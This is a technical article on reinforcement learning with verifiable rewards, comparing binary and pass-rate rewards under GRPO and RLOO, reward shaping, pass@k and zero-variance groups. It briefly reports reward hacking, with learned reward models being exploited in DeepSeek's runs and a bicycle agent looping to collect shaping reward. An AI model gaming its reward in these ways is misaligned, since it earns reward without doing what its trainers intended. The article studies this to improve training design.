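# Binary and fractional rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiers

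## Verifiers, rewards and how a model learns from them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The trainer gives the model a task, samples several attempts, checks each one and converts the result into a numerical reward. The trainer then updates the model's parameters to make attempts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The cycle repeats with new tasks and the slightly changed model. This method requires tasks and a way to check the results, but no written solutions for the model to copy.

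The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models. Until then, rewards usually came from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgements to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the rest of the training setup but replaced the reward model with a function that checked answers. The function returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else (the 10 only sets the scale, and most later work uses 1). The team also tried adding the reward model's scores to the function's, but results were better without them.

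The verifier is the component that checks the model's output. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, list the common kinds: a program that compares final answers or symbolic forms for mathematics, one that runs tests for code, and a parser or schema for structured output. When no program can check the output, a trainer can use a judge model, which is another language model that works through a written checklist. This also counts as a verifier. A check is a single item that the verifier tests, such as a unit test, an assertion or a line of the checklist.

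One reason to prefer a plain program where one will do is that learned reward models can be prone to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the task's author wanted. The Chinese company DeepSeek found this problem in large training runs, so it used rule-based rewards instead of learned reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The model being trained is called the policy, because one can treat it as a probability distribution over attempts. Given a task $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns every possible text $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. One sampled attempt is called a rollout. The rollouts for the same task form a group, and the trainer compares them with one another. In the DeepSeek run, each training step sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts in 32 groups.

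### Two ways to score ten tests

In a small programming exercise, for example, a function receives a list of room bookings, each with a start and end time, and must return them in chronological order with overlapping bookings merged. Each of the exercise's ten unit tests runs the function on a fixed input and compares the output with the correct one. Tests 1 to 3 use lists that need no change, including an empty one. Tests 4 to 7 use short, ordered lists with overlaps. Test 8 has bookings that are out of order, test 9 has one booking wholly inside another, and test 10 has 100,000 overlapping bookings in random order and a time limit of a few seconds.

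Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the formulas. Let $K$ be the number of tests, and let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is the share of tests passed:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

The binary reward pays only for a full pass, an attempt that passes every check:

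$$R_{\text{bin}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x,y) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fractional reward, in its plainest form, is the pass rate itself:

$$R_{\text{frac}}(x,y) = r(x,y)$$

(Other fractional rewards give some checks more weight, or withhold partial credit until the attempt clears some condition.)

With ten tests, the pass rate changes in steps of 0.1. A function that returns its input unchanged passes only tests 1 to 3, so its pass rate is 0.3 and its binary reward is 0. A function that compares every booking with every other one merges them correctly but runs out of time on test 10, so its pass rate is 0.9 and its binary reward is also 0.

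When a task has only one check, the two formulas give the same number. Mathematics problems with exact answers have only one check, and RLVR began largely with them. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* were mathematics questions, for which the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the reference. The other half were instructions with a checkable constraint on the output. *Tulu 3* left more complex verifiers to later work, but noted that others had already begun training on feedback from running code.

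*DeepSeek-R1* used a wider range of problems. On 26,000 mathematics questions, the model received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The team left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Another 22,000 multiple-choice science questions also had a binary reward. The programming tasks were 17,000 competition problems with hidden test cases and 8,000 bugs from real software projects, where the corrected program had to pass all its unit tests. The model also received a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for putting its reasoning between the required markers, so the total reward was not strictly 0 or 1.

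Work on code introduced tasks with many checks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Li and colleagues describe the binary reward as the usual choice for code, but they also point to several recent projects that use the pass rate as the reward to get some signal from hard problems.

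The same choice had come up earlier, in evaluating models. The paper that introduced APPS, another collection of programming problems, reported both the share of problems each model solved outright and the share of unit tests it passed. According to Chen and colleagues, the second number was included only because the first was so low that it was noisy. They dropped the second and kept the first. The choice matters more in training, where the score changes the model instead of only describing a finished one.

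### From scores to an update

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, the average over tasks and over the attempts that the policy would produce. The trainer cannot enumerate every possible program, so it needs a way to estimate, from a handful of samples, which change to the parameters would raise that average. The policy gradient supplies one:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

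Here $J$ is the expected reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make rollout $y$ more likely. Each rollout's direction is multiplied by its reward minus a baseline $b$, so the step makes the rollout more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. A test suite can supply the reward because the reward is only a multiplier, and the trainer doesn't have to differentiate through the test suite or know how it works.

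The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout it scores. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) explain why in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The baseline contributes $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that gradient is zero because the sum is always 1. A good baseline reduces the noise in the update by making it depend on whether a rollout did better or worse than the policy usually does on that task, which is much steadier than the raw reward.

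PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with the extra network. Its method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task, uses their average reward as the baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

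$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In that first version, a learned reward model assigned the rewards $r_i$ to 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* used the same formula with rule-based rewards.

The other common choice is RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, an older estimator that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models. It compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not divide by anything:

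$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose a group of four rollouts gets the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25, and the squared distances from it average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about −0.58 for each failure and +1.73 for the success. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gives −0.5 and +1.5.) RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three rollouts, which is one third for each failure and zero for the success, so the advantages are about −0.33 and +1.

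The RLOO numbers are the distances from the mean multiplied by 4/3. Bay and Yearick prove that for any group of size $G$, subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$. This constant factor is equivalent to a change in the learning rate, so only GRPO's other step, dividing by the standard deviation, makes it a different method from RLOO.

Suppose the four rollouts are answers to the bookings exercise: one that crashes at once, the lazy one, the slow one and a correct one. Their binary rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, as in the example above, but their pass rates are all different.

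| Rollout | Tests passed | Binary reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | Pass-rate reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0 | −1.32 | −0.73 |
| Returns its input | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0.3 | −0.60 | −0.33 |
| Correct but slow | 9 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0.9 | +0.84 | +0.47 |
| Correct | 10 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.08 | +0.60 |

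The two rewards differ most on the slow program. The binary reward gives it the same negative advantage as the program that crashed, while the pass rate gives it a positive advantage not far below the correct program's. Under the pass rate, the correct program's GRPO advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.08 because the slow program also scores above the group's mean.

Partial credit in this form still grades the attempt as a whole. The reward arrives only when the text is complete, so Ahmadian and colleagues treat the entire text as a single action, and Mishra and colleagues show that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (the word fragments the model builds its text from) in a rollout. The slow program scores 0.9, but that score doesn't show which lines were responsible for the nine passed tests, so the comparison loop that makes the program slow is reinforced exactly as much as the lines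 that are right. Over many groups, some of this error cancels out, because a line that appears equally often in good and bad attempts is reinforced in some and discouraged in others.

In practice, GRPO and PPO also clip the update, which limits how far the policy can move on one batch of rollouts, and many runs penalise drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither step changes the advantages computed above.

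### Measuring the result

The plainest measure of a trained model is its single-attempt accuracy: how often one rollout is a full pass. For a given task this is the success probability $p$. Papers on code usually report pass@k beside it, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is a full pass. If $p$ is known and the attempts are independent, that chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

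and pass@1 is just $p$.

In practice one has to estimate it. Chen and colleagues sample $n$ attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the number $c$ that pass every test, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the fraction of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no full pass. With ten samples, two of them correct, and $k = 5$, the ratio is 56/252, so the estimate of pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula would give about 0.67, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

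The two measures can differ widely. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each and about 70% with a hundred. On one of the problems they print as examples, its success probability was 0.005 per sample, so a single try will almost always fail, but a hundred tries have roughly a 39% chance of producing at least one correct solution.

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who will run the model's first answer. Pass@k at a large $k$ comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. Training can raise one while lowering the other, for instance by making the model repeat the solutions it already finds often and lose the rarer ones. Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO under each reward, and the pass-rate version finished slightly ahead on pass@1 (40.9% against 40.6%) but behind on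 pass@16 (55.6% against 57.6%). Neither gap is large, but the two rewards would look equal on pass@1 alone.

Pass@k is also useful during training, because when $k$ equals the group size, it is the chance that a group contains at least one full pass. With a pass rate of $p = 0.005$ per rollout and 16 rollouts per group, that chance is about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every binary reward is zero, so every advantage is zero too.

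## What each reward asks the model to maximise

Pass rates would differ within many of those groups, so a fractional reward would often provide a training signal. It would also change what the model is trained to maximise, because training raises the average of whatever score the trainer chooses as the reward.

The average binary reward over a policy's attempts at a task is the share that score 1, which is the success probability $p$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) start from this identity in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and point out that RLOO gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $p$. Averaged over many groups, RLOO's updates with a binary reward therefore move the policy in the direction that increases $p$ fastest.

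For the fractional reward, one can average each test separately and then add up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{bin}}] = \Pr(s_1 = 1, \dots, s_K = 1) = p \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{frac}}] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s_k = 1)$$

The success probability is the chance that the policy passes all the tests in the same attempt. The expected pass rate is the average fraction of tests it passes, regardless of whether it passes them together. Suppose there are two tests. One policy passes both on half of its attempts and neither on the rest, while another passes exactly one on every attempt. Both have an expected pass rate of 0.5, but the first has a success probability of 0.5 and the second has a success probability of 0.

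### Nine tests every time or ten tests half the time

Suppose the model can approach the bookings exercise in two ways. Approach A is the slow program from before, which always runs out of time on test 10 but passes the other nine. Approach B sorts the bookings by start time, then merges them in a single pass. This is fast enough for test 10, but the merging step is easy to get wrong. Half the time, the model writes it correctly and passes all ten tests. The other half, a mistake in the comparison leaves the list sorted but unmerged, so the program passes only tests 1 to 3 and test 8, whose bookings are out of order but do not overlap.

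Approach A is better under the fractional reward because its expected pass rate is 0.9, while B's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. B is better under the binary reward because its success probability is 0.5, while A's is 0. Both rewards score a full pass above any other single attempt. Their rankings differ only for averages, because B's failures are much worse than A's.

The advantages show how this plays out in training. If the policy currently picks A and B equally often, its average pass rate is 0.8 and its average binary reward is 0.25. In a large group, subtracting those averages gives roughly these numbers:

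| Attempt | Share of attempts | Pass-rate reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B, correct | 1/4 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B, with the slip | 1/4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.25 |

Under the pass rate, a correct B program gets twice the advantage of an A program, but broken B programs bring B's average advantage down to −0.1. A's average is +0.1, so the policy shifts towards A. Under the binary reward, B's average advantage is +0.25 and A's is −0.25, so the policy shifts towards B.

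Under the fractional reward, whether B beats A depends on how often B works and how many tests it passes when it fails. If B works a share $s$ of the time, its expected pass rate is $0.4 + 0.6s$, which beats A's 0.9 only when $s$ is above five sixths, or about 83%. If B's failures passed eight tests instead of four, the threshold would be 50%. Under the binary reward, B is better for any $s$ above zero, even one in a thousand.

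The table leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For a single task and a large group this makes little difference, because the standard deviation barely changes from one group to the next. In a group of two it matters a lot, because the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1 however far apart they are, so A and B would come out equal. The division also changes how tasks are weighted against one another. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that with binary rewards, large groups and no clipping, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin(\sqrt{p})$ on each task instead of $p$. This function increases with $p$, so the best policy for a single task stays the same. However, the function is steepest near 0 and 1, so the same gain in $p$ counts for more there. For example, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.06 on one task adds 0.29 to GRPO's objective, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 on another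 adds 0.20, even though the second change adds more to the average success probability.

### When the two goals agree

Both rewards have a maximum of 1, and a policy averages 1 under either one if and only if it passes every test on every attempt. So if the model can do this on a task, the two rewards have the same best policies.

Near perfection, they almost agree. With ten tests, a failed attempt scores at most 0.9, so an average pass rate of 0.99 requires at least 90% of attempts to be full passes. In general, if the average pass rate is $m$, then

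$$p \ge 1 - K(1 - m)$$

This bound weakens quickly as the number of tests grows. With ten tests and an average of 0.9, the success probability could be as low as 0, as it is for A, or as high as 0.9, for a policy that passes all ten tests in 90% of attempts and none in the rest. With 100 tests, the success probability could be 0 even at an average of 0.99.

A model still learning a task is usually far from perfect, so the shared optimum is a poor guide to what it will learn. Training moves the policy in small steps, each following the slope of the expected reward at the current policy. In the bookings example, rewarding the pass rate shifts attempts from B to A while also reinforcing correct programs over broken ones within B. If B's success rate passes 83% before A takes over, training can continue to the shared optimum. If A takes over first, the model hardly ever tries B again and gets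 almost no more practice at it. Some models may never be able to get B right more than half the time, however long they train. For them, A is the best available policy under the pass rate.

### Which goal is the right one

Calling a reward "verifiable" does not specify what it asks the model to maximise. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) defines the optimal policy as the one most likely to pass the verifier, which makes the binary goal the standard by definition. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses "verifiable" more broadly, for any reward that rules or a judge model can compute, including rewards with partial credit or penalties for length and slowness.

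The main argument for the binary goal in software is that people need the whole program to work. A function that mishandles nested bookings will return wrong schedules without warning, which may be worse than having no function at all. Tests also cover only a sample of the inputs a program will receive, so one failed test often indicates a whole class of failures. Anyone who has the tests can discard the attempts that fail them, so they would need two attempts on average to get a working program from B, but would never get one from A.

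Even so, some failed tests matter much less than others. A's program is slow but correct, and a small office with forty bookings could use it for years. Someone who cannot run the tests and must use the model's first program may well be better off with A than with an even chance of a correct program or a badly broken one.

Partial credit is easier to justify for a written report with ten requirements. If the report meets nine of them but leaves out a comparison with last year's figures, the reader still has most of what they asked for and can add the rest, so it should score higher than a blank page. The exception is a requirement that everything else depends on. If the figures are invented, meeting the other nine requirements hardly matters.

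The pass rate also depends on how the author divides up the tests. Suppose the author of the bookings exercise adds nine more tests with 100,000 bookings each. A now passes 9 of 19 tests, or 0.47, while B averages 0.61. The programs haven't changed, but B is now ahead under the fractional reward too. Adding these near-duplicate tests doesn't change the binary reward in this example. The binary reward's weakness is that a single unimportant test, such as one that requires the exact wording of an error message, can reduce an otherwise good program's reward to 0.

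If the trainer wants to maximise the share of checks passed, the fractional reward is the right goal. Difficulty arises when the trainer wants full passes and adds partial credit only to help the model learn. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping, and they used it long before language models.

### Reward shaping and the circling bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle while riding it to a goal. To make this easier to learn, they rewarded progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward on every lap.

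Riding in a loop accumulated reward because riding towards the goal earned a bonus and riding away from it carried no penalty. If approaching by ten metres earns 10 and retreating by ten metres earns 0, a lap that does both earns 10. With a penalty of 10 for the retreat, the lap would earn 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of repair into a theorem. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. The trainer picks any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each state a number. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

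$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. Ng and colleagues prove that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential is. A poor potential may slow learning down, but it does not change what the best policy is. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) relies on this when it uses a language model's scores as the potential. If a language model writes an unrestricted reward function instead, the paper warns, its mistakes can change which policy is best.

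The theorem's converse is that any change to the reward, other than a potential-based one or a rescaling, can make a worse policy score best in some task, unless the trainer knows more about the task. For example, trainers usually do not know whether the model can learn to pass every test every time, but if they know that it can, replacing the binary reward with the pass rate preserves the best policy, even though the pass rate does not have the potential-based form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

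### Why a score paid at the end falls outside the theorem

For a language model, the state is the task plus the text written so far, and an action adds the next token. The attempt ends in a final state $s_N$, the finished text. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the bonuses over a whole attempt of this finite kind:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

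Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot affect which attempt at a task is best, because every attempt begins from the same prompt. The final potential can affect this because it depends on what the model wrote.

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With the bonus included, the first ending scores $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second scores $1000\gamma$, so the second scores higher whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends.

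Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is an estimate of how well the program is going. The estimate starts at 0.1, rises to 0.3 and then 0.7 as the model writes, and drops to 0 when the program is finished. The bonuses are +0.2, +0.4 and −0.7, which add up to −0.1. The bonuses for any other attempt at the same task would also add up to −0.1, however good or bad the attempt was.

The pass rate is not a bonus that the theorem permits. The permitted bonuses have the same total for every attempt at a task, whereas the pass rate is 0.3 for the program that returns its input and 0.9 for the slow one. Setting the potential to the pass rate at the finished program and to zero everywhere else would make the last step's bonus equal the pass rate, but Grześ rules out nonzero final potentials.

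The lack of a guarantee still matters when the trainer keeps the binary reward and adds the pass rate to it at equal weight. A's expected reward is then 0.9 and B's is $0.4 + 1.6s$, so A earns more whenever B works less than about 31% of the time, even though A never produces a full pass.

This failure differs from the bicycle's because the model receives the pass rate only once, at the end, and so cannot collect it repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for milestone bonuses. Giving a bonus only once prevents repeated collection, but it can still change which course of action earns the most reward.

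It is also not enough for every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* proves this property for a reward that gives a correct answer a base amount and sometimes a bonus. The pass rate has the same property, since only a full pass scores 1, but A still beats B under it. A does not win under the paper's reward because that reward follows a stricter rule, that an incorrect answer never scores above 0.

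Permitted shaping cannot rescue a zero-variance group either, at least when the trainer adds up the bonuses and gives each rollout a single total. Let $c = -\Phi(s_0)$ be that total. Every rollout in the group gets the same $c$, so it disappears when the trainer subtracts the group mean:

$$(R_i + c) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j + c) = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The standard deviation does not change, so the advantages in GRPO and RLOO stay the same. If the prompt's potential is 0.1, four failed rollouts that had rewards of 0 now have rewards of −0.1, and their advantages are still zero. This group can provide a signal only if the final score differs between failed attempts, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover any such score.

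Shaping can still help the classical algorithms because they learn from individual steps. Q-learning, for example, adds the bonus to the reward for the agent's latest move, so a promising move can gain value before the agent reaches the goal. A language model's trainer can also give different parts of an attempt different amounts of credit, but this does not automatically come with the guarantee of potential-based shaping. *VICT* (2026) uses information from the verifier to adjust the advantages of individual steps in long tasks. It states that its method lacks the guarantee, and it leaves to experiment whether the bias the method introduces improves learning for the same number of rollouts.

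## How rare success starves the gradient

Under a binary reward, a group has zero variance if every rollout is a full pass or if every rollout fails. Suppose each of the $G$ rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is $p^G$, and the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^G$. Both cannot happen in the same group, so the two chances add up:

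$$\Pr(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a hard task, nearly all of this comes from the groups in which everything fails.

| Success probability $p$ | $G = 4$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

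The formula is symmetric, so it gives the same values for a task the model solves 99% of the time as for one it solves 1% of the time. A weak gradient matters much less at 99%, because the model has little left to learn from that task.

Larger groups help most with tasks of moderate difficulty. At a success probability of 5%, going from 8 rollouts per group to 64 cuts the share of zero-variance groups from 66% to 4%. At 0.1%, the share only falls from 99.2% to 93.8%. At that lower probability, 64 rollouts have a 6.2% chance of including at least one success whether they form one group or eight, because the number of successes a trainer finds depends on the total number of rollouts, not on how they are grouped.

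### Why the average over tasks is worse

Training sets mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 2% of the time and the other half 98% of the time, for a mean success rate of 50%. With this mixture, 85% of groups of eight attempts have zero reward variance. If the model solved every task 50% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups would.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, explain this with Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function (one whose curve bends upwards) is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The second derivative of the zero-variance chance with respect to $p$ is

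$$G(G-1)\big(p^{G-2} + (1-p)^{G-2}\big)$$

This is never negative for groups of two or more, so the function is convex. The mean success rate therefore gives only a lower bound on the share of groups without a signal.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 rollouts per problem. The formula gave a zero-variance share of 59% for groups of 4, 44% for groups of 8, 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. Drawing groups of 8 directly from the logged rollouts gave 43%, so the formula's assumption of independent rollouts caused little error.

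They also classify 11.2% of the problems as silent at every group size, because the model solved them in none or all of its 64 rollouts. That figure is probably too high. According to the table above, a problem with a 1% success probability has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 rollouts, but it would eventually produce a mixed group.

The same effect shows up in small training runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 32 groups of eight answers in each step. From the model's average accuracy of 18.3%, Hou calculated that 80% of groups, or about 26 of the 32, would contain both right and wrong answers. The first batches of two runs contained only 23 and 14 such groups. Both counts are below 26, as expected from Jensen's inequality, though two batches are not much evidence.

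*EP-GRPO* (2026) counted zero-variance groups throughout a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, again with groups of eight. They made up 58.77% of 16,882 steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The count includes groups in which every answer is right, so the rise could reflect the model's improvement, although *EP-GRPO* takes it as evidence that models do not outgrow the problem. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with 6,000 tasks and starting difficulties taken from Big-Math, the share rose towards 100% because the policy was mastering the tasks.

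### Three problems called sparse reward

"Sparse reward" can mean that a group contains no success, that successes are too few to give a reliable update, or that a long attempt gets only one score. More rollouts can help with the first two problems but do little for the third.

When no rollout succeeds, the reward contributes nothing to the update, though any penalty for drifting from a reference model still applies. Hou's model answered only 0.08% of GSM8K questions correctly when its prompt described the answer format without giving worked examples. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain only failures, so only about 40 of the 6,400 groups sampled in a 200-step run would include a success. The model had more trouble giving an answer at all than doing the arithmetic. It produced the required answer tags in 62.6% of its responses, but often put nothing resembling an answer inside them.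 One response repeated the question and another contained scraps of web code. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3% before any training.

Rare successes make the update noisy. If $k$ of a group's $G$ rollouts succeed, the GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

When only one of 16 rollouts succeeds, normalizing by the group's mean and standard deviation gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about +3.87, and gives each failure about −0.26. The success's advantage equals in magnitude those of the 15 failures combined. If the model reached the right answer through two mistakes that cancelled out, the update reinforces both mistakes with that same +3.87. In an evenly split group, each of the eight successes gets +1, so the peculiarities of any one attempt matter less.

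A lone success gets a large advantage, but that does not make the group's whole update large. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a group with binary rewards equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions for successes and for failures. The standard deviation is 0.24 with one success in 16 and 0.5 with eight, so for the same difference in directions, the group with one success moves the policy about half as far as the group with eight. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the variance, and the group with one success moves the policy less than a quarter as far.

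Hou's experiments show how much learning from rare successes can depend on luck. When the prompt contained only the question, the model's accuracy was 0.23%, or about 0.6 correct responses among the 256 in each step. After 80 steps of training, one run had reached 8.9% and another, with the same settings but a different random seed, had reached 1.3%. Hou attributes the gap to which few responses happened to be correct early on. Part of the better run's gain came from learning the answer format, as the share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 23% to 69%.

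Even if half the rollouts succeed, a single score for a long attempt doesn't show which steps mattered. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCOPE-RL* that before a model learns to solve a problem, correct intermediate steps receive no reward unless the final answer is also correct. Once the model can solve it, a rambling solution with a local error receives the same reward as a clean one. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on final answers alone, its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 55.8%, but its responses grew 21% longer. A judge model rated 57% of the steps as useful, barely more than the 55% before training.

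Larger groups do little to solve this problem. Mishra and colleagues measured how the rollouts in groups of two, four and eight contributed to the gradient, and found that the contributions lay along roughly two directions at every group size. The extra rollouts improved the comparison between whole attempts but did not distinguish the individual steps.

A task can also stay unsolved after receiving usable updates. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, tasks that failed to improve contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for tasks that improved. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the tasks that failed to improve never had a mixed group. Perhaps two noisy updates were too few. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't seem to have held these tasks back, since it enlarged their updates by about 17% more than those of easy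 tasks.

### Replacing the group mean with a fixed reference

Nie and colleagues tested how much zero-variance groups matter by changing the baseline. Their fixed-reference advantage depends only on the rollout's own reward $r$:

$$A = 2r - 1$$

A correct rollout gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1, even if every other rollout in the group has the same result.

The paper reports training Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K for 200 steps with groups of four. The comparison runs used GRPO's advantage, although the paper labels them DrGRPO, which usually means a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In one of these runs, 69% of the 800 logged groups had zero variance, with about 55% all wrong and 14.5% all right. If the model had a 25% chance of answering each question correctly, the formula would predict zero variance in only 32% of groups.

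The paper gives an even higher figure for groups of two, 90%, but this appears to count part of the problem twice. The model got both answers wrong on 57.5% of questions and both right on 22.5%, a total of 80%. The remaining 20% were mixed groups, with one right and one wrong. The 90% comes from treating each mixed group as a question with a true success probability of 0.5 and adding half of them to the 80% as expected zero-variance groups.

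The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test questions, averaged over runs with different random seeds.

| Advantage | Group size | Runs | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 25.5% | – |
| GRPO | 4 | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| Fixed reference | 4 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| Fixed reference | 8 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

If zero-variance groups were holding GRPO back, results should improve when those groups get an update or become rarer, and they improved in both cases. With groups of four, GRPO gained 2.9 points over the untrained model, while the fixed reference, which gives zero-variance groups an update, gained 48.3. Doubling the group size, which makes such groups rarer, raised GRPO to 81.7%, still 4.1 points behind the fixed reference.

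Nie and colleagues made the first test more convincing by also trying an advantage that gives each rollout in a zero-variance group of four only +1/4 or −1/4. It reached 45.9%, between the other two. At a success probability of 25%, its average update is smaller than GRPO's (1.02 times the gradient of $p$, against 1.43 times), so larger average steps cannot explain why it did better than GRPO.

The test with larger groups is harder to interpret because those runs also accumulated gradients over eight batches instead of four before each update and cut the maximum training response length from 256 tokens to 192. The improvement is also surprisingly large for the likely change in the number of useful groups. On Big-Math, going from groups of four to eight raises the share of mixed groups only from 41% to 56%.

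*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) also found that GRPO improves with larger groups, mainly because fewer of them lack a signal. But in *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue for groups of two. According to the abstract on Hugging Face, these performed on par with groups of 16 with an eighth of the rollouts. So a model can still learn from small groups, provided that the run as a whole produces enough groups with mixed rewards.

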